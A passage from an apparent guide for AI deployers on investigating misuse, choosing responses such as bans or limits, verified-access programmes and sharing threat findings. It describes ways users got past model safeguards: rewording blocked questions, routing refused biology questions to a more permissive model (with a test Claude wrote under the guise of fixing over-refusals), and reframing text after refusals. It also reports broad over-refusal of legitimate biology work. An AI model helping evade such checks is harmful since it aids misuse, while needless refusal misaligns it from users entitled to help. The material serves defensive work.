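The 832 accounts also can't show how common malware development is among people who misuse Claude. They are only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, according to its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map. Someone who builds malware leaves long stretches of code in the logs, so their account is more likely to qualify than that of someone who asks two questions about a password.

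For example, suppose a company had banned 5,000 accounts for hacking, of which 1,000 had developed malware. If 560 of those 1,000 left enough detail to map, but only 272 of the other 4,000 did, the study would contain 832 accounts, 67% of which had developed malware. The true share among all the banned accounts would be 20%. The real distortion may be much smaller, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

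Comparisons within the sample are more useful to investigators. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 overall. This difference is partly expected, since the scoring gives such activities a high weight.

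The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that more actors were using Claude inside networks they had already entered, but accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Counting techniques was a weak way to find the most dangerous actors. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100. It had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools and let the agent carry out much of the attack. An investigator who finds an agent in a case should therefore record which decisions the agent made and which a person made, even though ATT&CK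 has no number for this.

### A tip about a radio station

Propaganda is harder to recognise from the text alone. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, Central African Republic, who used Claude to write material for a local radio station. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. The company found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

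The rest of the account's activity was more revealing. The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and write criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The user scored the articles, then asked Claude which staff to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user renamed it in neutral terms and carried on. The user also forged government documents and kept files on opposition politicians. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

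Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an organisation believed to have come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

The investigators rated the operation's reach as Category Four on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far such campaigns spread. The lowest category is for content that stays within one community on one platform. This operation scored higher because it was on the radio every day and local news outlets carried its material. A deployer can't measure reach from its own logs, because it can't see where the text goes once the user copies it elsewhere. It also can't rely on the user's figures. In a Malaysian case, the operator's dashboard recorded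 millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify.

Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were discovered through outside tips. One tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its platform. That tip led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

### A grant application that might have been ordinary science

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Anthropic acknowledges that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

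The application did not make clear which of these the applicants had in mind. It described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic does not offer its service in their regions, so the platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers had also built a way to use another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

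Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Later, the platform's developer added a test that failed if a forbidden biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

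The research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. That description could be a disguise or accurate, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names and institutions for that reason, and because naming them could put them at risk.

There is strong evidence that the platform broke Anthropic's access rules, but much weaker evidence that anyone planned a weapon. Hiding a location is a poor sign of bad intent here, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude. Rerouting refused questions is more worrying, but researchers whose harmless project keeps triggering a classifier would also want to do that. An investigator can document all of this and still have to record the purpose as unknown.

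### How threat actors have changed since November 2025

Anthropic and Google both say that hackers are giving AI agents more of the work. Anthropic reports that the method used in the November 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of threat actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some used PentAGI, a publicly available framework that supplies much of the software needed to run an attack with agents.

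Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) on 8 September. In the 16 November edition, the group wrote that threat actors were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Both editions cover misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools.

Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show that most hackers now work this way. In the broader sample that Guru and colleagues studied, few accounts used Claude for lateral movement. People still choose the targets and review the results in many of the most automated operations.

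OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign that used ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. They had also set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local staff, who did not know they were working for Russians.

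OpenAI nevertheless put the Russian campaign in Category 5, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. A model can therefore play a small part in a campaign that reaches many people, which is one reason to assess uplift separately from harm.

The Russian campaign fits a pattern OpenAI had found before the espionage disclosure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that threat actors were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Anthropic saw the same in several of its influence cases, where Claude took over the job of an editor in an established newsroom. Other cases were more automated. One person in Bangladesh, for example, used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce false stories in batches.

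The two companies also agree that threat actors combine models, as the dating-app studio did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says these actors may use different models at different points in an operation.

### What the published cases leave out

These reports cover only misuse that a company noticed and chose to publish. A careful hacker who never triggered a classifier, or who ran an open-weight model on their own computer, does not appear in them. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a larger investigations team.

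Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, since it consists of private conversations and account records. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without question. The companies also have an interest in appearing watchful and showing that their models are powerful. But Anthropic published some unflattering details, such as a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

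Outside sources support parts of some cases. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, and *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Anthropic's account of a company that built tools for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. Such support makes it more likely that an operation existed, but it gives readers much less information about what the model contributed, which only the company that ran the model can see.

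### What an operator without a threat team can do

The employee at the coding company needed no specialist training for this work. An ordinary application operator can save the logs, read the conversation around a flag, search for accounts with the same card or computer, and call a client to confirm permission. One person could probably finish a case like that in a day, and most false alarms in well under an hour. The operator needs to choose that person in advance, and a second person to take over if an alert concerns the first.

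The employee should save the records first, because routine deletion may remove the earliest evidence while they wait for the customer's reply. Operators whose provider stores nothing may have only their own login and payment records, but these can still show that an account was stolen or that several accounts are linked.

An operator should also decide what it won't attempt. It shouldn't run suspicious programs on office computers or pose as a buyer to draw a suspect out. It also shouldn't try to say which government is behind an account, and can record "unknown" instead, since Anthropic's investigators often reach only medium or low confidence even with far more evidence.

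Mapping a case to ATT&CK is optional for a small firm. If someone on the staff knows the catalogue, the mapping will help a security company understand the case faster, but a clear list of actions with times is nearly as useful. A travel agency or a coding company cannot judge the science in a biology request like the chikungunya application. It can record who asked, what the model answered and which institution the user named, and leave the assessment to the developer or another specialist.

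## Stopping misuse: warnings, limits, bans and withdrawal

Once an investigator has documented a case, the deployer can warn the customer, limit how fast they can use the model, switch off a feature, close the account or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from everyone. Closing the account can punish an honest customer whose key was stolen, and it barely delays a group with a hundred other accounts.

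### Five kinds of response

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five kinds. They wrote for developers, but cloud platforms and application operators can take most of the same measures against their own customers. The speeds in the table are rough and apply only where the controls already exist.

| Response | Who can do it | Speed | Cost to honest users | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
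| Restrict users: block some, or admit only approved ones | The application operator for one user; the cloud platform or developer for a whole business | Minutes | Small for one correct block; large if a business loses service | The person has other accounts or uses a stolen one |
| Limit frequency: cap requests, users or applications | Whoever meters the traffic | Minutes | Heavy users have to wait | A few requests are enough, or the actor spreads them over many accounts |
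| Limit features: filter answers, shorten conversations, restrict retraining or agents | Anyone in the chain for filters; whoever controls the weights for changes to the model | Minutes for a switch, weeks for retraining | Everyone who needs the feature loses it | A jailbreak gets past the filter |
| Forbid uses, or cut off the tools they need | Whoever writes the terms or connects the tools | Minutes for a tool, longer for new terms | Lawful customers in that field lose service | Threat actors ignore the terms, and nobody checks |
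| Shut the model down | The operator for its product, the platform for its service, the developer wherever it controls access | Minutes to hours after the decision | Everyone loses service | Copies of the weights are in circulation, or another model will do |

Limiting how often people can use a model helps when a deployer can see the harm but can't tell who is causing it. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about stolen chip secrets, the company brings back its hourly limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the threat actors. Such a limit would greatly hinder mass phishing, which takes many requests, but would do almost nothing to stop someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

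Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic both trained and serves, shows how a broad limit on features can block legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model in June with almost all biology queries rerouted to a weaker model. Anthropic knew that this would catch many harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, who complained that the model would not help people working on AI for cancer. Anthropic replied that Fable had handled 95% of cases in its tests without rerouting them, but that is an average, and biologists would have been rerouted far more often. In August a retrained classifier cut the biology reroutings by about 85%, though questions about virology,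 toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Shutting down a model is easiest while few people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because its answers contained invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once hospitals or power companies have built it into their work. They also describe a case where only full withdrawal would be enough. Attackers use a rival's leaked model to find jailbreaks faster than the company can fix them. Because the attackers could also hack into approved customers' accounts, the company withdraws the model from everyone until it has better defences.

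With an open-weight model, these measures are left to whoever hosts it. A hospital that hosts the model can block a member of staff from using it, but nobody can block a person who runs it at home.

A warning is milder than any of these responses. It often works on an employee who didn't know the rules, and it takes up only a few minutes of an honest customer's time. But it also alerts a threat actor to the monitoring.

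### Choosing a response

The choice between a warning, a limit, a ban and withdrawal depends on how severe the harm could be, how confident the deployer is that misuse is happening, and whether the harm and the response can be reversed. A bank may refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a stolen medical file. Similarly, a deployer can lift a pause in seconds but can't restore conversations it has deleted.

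1. Hold any action that can't be undone, such as an email waiting to go out or a command that an agent is about to run.
2. Check whether someone has stolen the account. If so, disable the stolen key or login and call the owner, who needs a new one and not a ban.
3. Estimate the severity: how many people could suffer, how badly, and whether anyone could put it right.
4. Estimate confidence separately for three claims: that somebody broke a rule, that they meant harm, and that this customer is the one responsible.
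5. Choose the narrowest response that stops the harm, using the table below.
6. Record who decided and why, and set a date to look at the case again.

| Possible harm | Low confidence | High confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor and repairable | Keep watching | Warn, then limit |
| Serious, such as fraud or data theft | Pause the risky feature and ask the customer to explain | Close the account and any others tied to the same person |
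| Catastrophic | Block the dangerous subject at once and find a specialist | Close the account, save the evidence and alert the authorities |

Pausing an account requires less evidence than banning it. Suppose that a one-day pause would cost an honest business $1,000, and that a fraudster would otherwise take $9,000 from victims that day. If p is the probability that the customer is a fraudster, the pause prevents an expected loss of 9,000p and causes one of 1,000(1 − p), so it is worthwhile if p is above 0.1. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence because the pause already protects the victims. But each further day of the pause would cost an honest business another $1,000, so the deployer needs to review the case quickly. Nobody can credibly estimate the harm from a biological weapon, but it is large enough that even a small probability justifies a temporary block.

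Software can take the first step when a response is needed within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for fast-moving failures, and human decisions when a case needs careful thought or the automatic thresholds have missed a problem.

Sometimes it is better to keep watching an account than to close it. After a ban, the actor knows which account the deployer has found, while a few more days of traffic may reveal other accounts, the victims or the person giving the orders. But while it watches, the deployer is knowingly serving someone it suspects, and it is partly responsible for any further victims. Watching is easiest to defend if the deployer can block the harmful use in the meantime, a named manager has approved it, and it ends on a fixed date. If an attack on a live network is under way, the deployer should cut off access.

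Monitoring can also continue after a ban. Anthropic closed the accounts of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had targeted about fifty organisations, then added monitoring to catch related activity.

### A probable fraud ring in a marketing tool

Suppose an application operator sells a tool that writes and sends marketing emails, using a model it rents. An alert shows that nine accounts, all opened in the same week, are active on one network. Six share a payment card and have written nearly identical messages about an unpaid customs fee on a parcel. The other three have written different messages. Together the nine have 40,000 emails queued, and 2,000 of the customs messages have already gone out.

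The harm is serious, and no one can recall a sent email. The operator has high confidence about the six accounts but low confidence about the other three, since many small businesses share an office network. It therefore freezes outgoing mail for all nine within minutes, which delays an honest sender's mail by a few hours. An employee then opens a safe preview of the link in the customs messages. The link leads to a copy of a postal service's payment page on a web address registered four days earlier.

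Because the queue is frozen, the operator can leave the six accounts open overnight, instead of closing them immediately, to see which other accounts the same computer logs in to. The ring may notice that its emails aren't arriving and move the text to another sender, so the operator closes the accounts the next morning whatever it has found. It also writes to the 2,000 people who received the messages, whose addresses are in its own records.

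One of the remaining three turns out to be a florist, so the operator releases the florist's mail with an apology and a refund. The other two don't answer, so their mail stays on hold until they show that they are real businesses. The model's developer could have done little of this, since it saw only requests for a polite email about customs.

### A possible biology threat from a university account

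A university gives 8,000 staff and students a research assistant that runs on a developer's API, and sends a hashed identifier with each user's requests. Over two weeks, one user asks how certain changes might help a virus spread. The developer's classifier blocks three of the questions, and the user rewords them and tries again.

The possible harm is catastrophic, but the evidence of intent is weak, because a virologist with a grant deadline might do the same. The university blocks biology questions for this user the same day, but the user can still get help with statistics or a cover letter. Suspending the whole university would deny access to 7,999 other people without reducing the risk any further.

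The university can identify the user, so its biosafety officer checks whether the user belongs to an approved project and telephones the head of the laboratory in case someone has stolen the login. The developer's specialists review the answers the model gave before the block and judge how dangerous they were.

If the project is real, the university can apply for verified access and keep the block in place until the developer approves the application. If the user invented the project, the university closes the account and contacts the authorities. If no one can establish whether the project is real, the university keeps the biology block, leaves the rest of the account open and monitors it. Leaving biology switched on to see what the user asks next would be a mistake, because even one answer could do harm and the university could not take it back.

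Anthropic went further in the chikungunya case, where sensitive research combined with attempts to conceal it was enough for a ban, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company deliberately erred on the side of caution. A user who logs in under their own name, at an institution that can vouch for them, gives much less reason for a ban.

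### More access for verified users

Refusing every dual-use request hinders defenders, so OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes in which their models refuse fewer requests from people who verify their identity and work. OpenAI gives the example of a publicly known flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, it gave a warning or offered a program to find vulnerable versions. For a verified user, it built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

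The table compares the two cybersecurity programmes, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access. Each company is both developer and deployer here.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| Who can apply | Individuals for Defense; organisations for all three | Adults for Blue; organisations for both |
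| Checks on individuals | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work | Identity check, paid plan, secure login with a physical key |
| Checks on organisations | Business registration and security controls; for Red Team, also evidence such as testers' certificates or an accreditation | Security capabilities, planned work and evidence of trustworthiness |
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense; two weeks for Red Team, though reviews are running late | None given |
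| Use in products for customers | Separate approval; not yet open to products whose customers can prompt the model | Not allowed, but there is a partner programme |
| After a refusal | Apply again after seven days | Individuals may retry if the system offers it; support staff can't override or explain the decision |

Anthropic's Defense level covers work such as analysing malware, and its Red Team level adds exploit writing and authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government and allows each organisation up to 25 users. It still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data at every level. In a letter that one recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) says it will keep blocking ransomware development whatever a customer's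 status.

OpenAI ties access more closely to particular models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needs Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs an additional approval. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of customers had the model at first.

Biology has separate programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions, which OpenAI assesses partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its standard safeguards cause some researchers considerable difficulty.

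Approved users can still be wrongly refused. Anthropic warns them that its classifiers may still block permitted work, and offers a form for reporting this. OpenAI asks them to send its support team the exact message and a short description of the task. Neither company gives a rate on its programme pages, and individual accounts vary too much for outsiders to estimate one. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards one morning and whose application the company approved within three hours. OpenAI admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting it back.

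These programmes leave out many small application operators. The company in an earlier example, which sells a security-testing tool, could use either programme for its own staff, but customers who can prompt the model directly would still get the ordinary refusals.

Criminals also have reason to steal verified accounts. Anthropic found criminals trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, partly to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed in reaching it. The risk of theft is a good reason for the physical keys and for Anthropic's rule that Defense customers replace access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from these customers.

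### Preparing before anything goes wrong

A deployer can act within minutes only if its contracts allow it to. The terms for OpenAI's cyber programme let the company suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Customers must immediately report suspected unauthorised use and cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. An application operator needs similar powers over its own users, though a fairer contract would also entitle them to a reason and a way to appeal.

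An organisation that deploys a model should also check what action its suppliers may take against it. For example, if a cloud platform can suspend a travel agency's account because of one fraudster, the agency needs a named contact at the platform and someone to answer that contact's emails at weekends.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to put one team in charge, agree in advance what will trigger each response, and arrange fallbacks for customers who can't do without the service. For the travel agency, a fallback might be an ordinary booking form. If the fallback is a second model, it needs its own safeguards, or a blocked user will get the answer from it instead.

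Tech Policy Press (2024) looked at the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none had a detailed plan for responding to an incident after release.

A drill shows whether the plan works. For example, a manager could report a fictitious stolen key on a Saturday night and time how long staff take to find the account, pause it, reach the owner and restore service. Teams often practise pausing the account but forget to practise restoring service, the step an honest customer will remember.

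### Appeals and wrongful bans

Users appealed only about 3.5% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded. If the unappealed bans were mistaken at the same rate, the total number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could still fall anywhere in a very wide range.

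The design of the appeal process matters more when so few people use it. The ban notice should name the rule and the date of the activity, so that a customer whose account was stolen can tell that they weren't using it then. The notice need not reveal which phrase or shared payment card led the deployer to flag the account. Someone other than the person who ordered the ban should decide the appeal by a stated deadline, and the deployer should keep the customer's data until then. A small company can ask a manager from another department to decide the appeal.

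Reversed bans can also help the deployer find errors in its classifiers. For example, if several security testers win their appeals in a month, the deployer should fix the classifier that keeps flagging them.

### When banned users come back

A determined threat actor expects to be banned and carries on anyway. The platform behind the chikungunya request was running again within days. The actor who attacked the thirty AI companies also had software that opened accounts in bulk on online exchanges and marketplaces. The software disguised each computer and network, solved the puzzles meant to keep out bots, read the confirmation emails and got through automated identity checks.

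Stricter identity checks don't fully solve this. The same actor sent victims to copies of verification pages that relayed everything to the real service, then took over the session once the victims had passed a genuine identity check. A deployer deceived this way would have a valid identity document on file for an account that someone else controls.

Replacing a stolen key can fail in a similar way. Anthropic describes criminals who tricked people into installing fake AI software that collected their logins. When a victim reset a login, the software picked up the new one and sent that too. The deployer should therefore tell the owner to clean the infected computer before it issues another key.

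Deployers can still make it slow and expensive for banned users to return. They can keep the payment details, device traces and prompt templates of banned accounts for a limited time and compare new sign-ups with them. Several matches justify a closer look or a delay before the new account can send bulk email. Other firms may also want a warning about the same actor. A single match proves little, because unrelated people may share an office network.

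## Sharing findings with developers and other deployers

A ban protects only the service that imposes it. Fraudsters banned from one marketing tool can sign up with a competitor the same day, and the competitor has to detect them itself unless someone warns it. Warnings can work even between rivals. For example, a tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned led Anthropic to the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

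If an operator tells the developer about a jailbreak, the developer can also fix the weakness for every other customer of its API.

### Who needs to tell whom

A deployer that reports a weakness to the developer should send the exact prompt and answer, the request ID and the model version, because engineers can rarely reproduce a jailbreak from a summary. If its contracts forbid sharing a customer's text, it can try to recreate the problem with an invented example. It also needs a monitored address to send the report to. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the developers that sign it to give downstream firms, users and others a clear channel for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks.

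A developer that warns a deployer about a user should include the hashed user ID or the request IDs, along with the times and the rule the user broke, so the deployer can find the account. Someone at the deployer then has to act on the warning, so the two companies should exchange names and phone numbers when they sign the contract. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running copies, in which case it can only publish its warning.

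Warnings between deployers are the hardest to arrange. Two deployers usually have no contract with each other and may be competitors. Their hashed user IDs may not match for the same person, so they need details that both can search for, such as a sign-up email address or a repeated prompt. They also have to agree on who else may see the information and how to correct mistakes.

### A sample report

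Suppose the marketing company from the earlier example wants to warn another email service about the six accounts that sent fake customs demands. It could send this report.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Sender | The marketing company's security contact, with a phone number; report 14, version 1 |
| What happened | Six linked accounts wrote and sent emails demanding an unpaid customs fee; the link led to a copy of a postal service's payment page |
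| When | First message on 12 May, 21:10 UTC; mail frozen at 21:45; accounts closed on 13 May, 08:00 |
| Indicators | Six sign-up email addresses; the web address of the fake page, registered on 8 May; the wording that the messages had in common |
| Confidence | High that one person or group ran all six accounts and meant to steal card details; identity unknown |
| Harm | 2,000 messages delivered; number of people who paid unknown |
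| The model's part | Wrote the messages; no jailbreak |
| Action taken | Froze the mail, closed the accounts, wrote to the recipients, told the postal service and the host of the fake page |
| Request | Compare new sign-ups with these indicators, and investigate a match before acting on it |
| Limits on onward sharing | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Expiry | Delete the email addresses on 13 November unless the sender renews the report |

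The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that security teams use to show how widely a report may be shared. Recipients of a report marked AMBER+STRICT may share it with colleagues who need it, but not with customers or other firms. The copy for the model's developer would add the request IDs and the full prompts, so that the developer can search for the same text from its other customers.

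The company's report leaves out the address of the office network that the ring shared with a florist, because another email service might block the florist too. It also leaves out the two accounts whose owners never answered, because the company has not established that the owners did anything wrong. It omits the names and addresses of the 2,000 recipients because they would not help anyone detect the ring. The payment card may be stolen, so its number should go only to the payment company, which can block the card and tell its owner. If a sample message greets a recipient by name, the company should replace the name with a placeholder.

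The suspects' email addresses stay in, even though they are personal data, because the other service needs them to find matching accounts. US agencies have to make a similar choice about personal data when they share cyber threat information. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a 2023 inspector general's review that found agencies had removed personally identifiable information before sharing.

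### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, runs the best-known channel between developers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports.

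The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between sharing, reporting and response, which people often confuse. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because it is legally required. Response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The marketing company is responding when it freezes the ring's mail and sharing when it warns another email service. Whether it must also report the fraud to an authority depends on the law.

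The Forum also wants the law to treat sharing findings with other companies separately from reporting to regulators. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a near miss automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. This is plausible, but the Forum's members would also benefit from having fewer reports to file.

Members may share three categories of information:

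- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. This category can include likely threat actors, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, hacking or a model's acting on its own.

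The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. They may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards, find weaknesses in their own systems and prepare for incidents. They may also use it in safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies and safety-related model development. For example, a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may train a classifier on it, but may not use it to improve its model's programming ability.

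These categories suit attacks on models and the gravest misuse, especially weapons work and advanced hacking, much better than they suit ordinary crime. The customs-fee ring had paid accounts, used no jailbreak and needed only a polite email, so its case would probably fall outside the agreement even if the marketing company were a member.

The Forum includes deployers of other companies' models, because Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud platforms, but ordinary application operators cannot be members. An operator can pass a finding to its supplier and hope that the supplier, if it is a member, raises it with the Forum.

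### What the Forum has achieved and what it keeps private

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. By May the Forum had credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

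The Frontier Model Forum has not said what those improvements were. Its public accounts don't give the number of reports, the time between a warning and a fix, or any case where a tip from one member led another to stop a threat actor. Some of this secrecy is sensible because publishing a list of jailbreaks would help attackers, but publishing the number of reports would not. The Future of Life Institute said the details of how companies carry out and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum's May brief has since clarified part of this by listing the permitted uses. The full agreement is still private, as a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

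The Frontier Model Forum said in both February and May that it wanted to bring in other companies, starting with other frontier developers, but its *Publications* page listed no new signatories as of 10 September. xAI remains outside the Forum, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI regularly shares incident information with other companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a separate body by early 2027, but its purpose is to set safety standards.

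Organisations outside the Frontier Model Forum can use the rating method in its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The method scores jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how wide a range of abilities they unlock, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. An operator that reports a hacking jailbreak could give these four ratings in the harm field, so that the developer knows which reports to read first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

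### Joint action on distillation

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share signs of illicit distillation through the Forum, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. The three companies planned to detect attempts linked to China and report them publicly. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT as early as January 2025, and outside experts later alleged that DeepSeek had also copied from Google's Gemini.

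Pooling information should help most at the start of an investigation. Khilar's timing method, for example, needs a few known accounts. If Google confirms that a group of accounts belongs to a distiller and passes on the payment details and the prompt template, Anthropic can search for both and may find the few accounts the method needs.

None of the three companies appears to have published results from the exchange, such as the number of accounts it helped them close. Distillation continued, including the Alibaba campaign of May to July. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that American developers were still warning the authorities about it in September. This doesn't prove that sharing failed, because nobody knows how much distillation there would have been without it.

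Martindale also identifies a clearer limit to sharing. A laboratory that buys other people's conversations from a reseller has no account that deployers could list, and a warning about the reseller helps only until the reseller opens new accounts.

It is also uncertain how distillation fits the Forum's agreement. The May brief, published five weeks after the announcement, doesn't mention distillation. Bulk copying through false accounts could count as unauthorised access. But the permitted uses all concern safety and security, and a company that blocks such copying is also protecting its revenue.

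### Antitrust law and the 2015 cyber law

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another and whether they may jointly refuse a customer. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. According to FDD, this exception has made AI companies cautious, because evidence of distillation can include a lot of user data and other information that bears on prices. FDD wants the two agencies to issue new guidance that covers distillation.

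The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, but smaller companies don't have its legal resources. They can reduce their antitrust risk by leaving prices, revenue and business plans out of their reports. Each recipient should also investigate and decide for itself whether to ban the customer, since an agreement among competitors to do so is much harder to defend than a warning.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some reports firmer protection by shielding companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat information for security purposes and follow its rules. One rule requires them to first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. People often call the law CISA 2015, but it is separate from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

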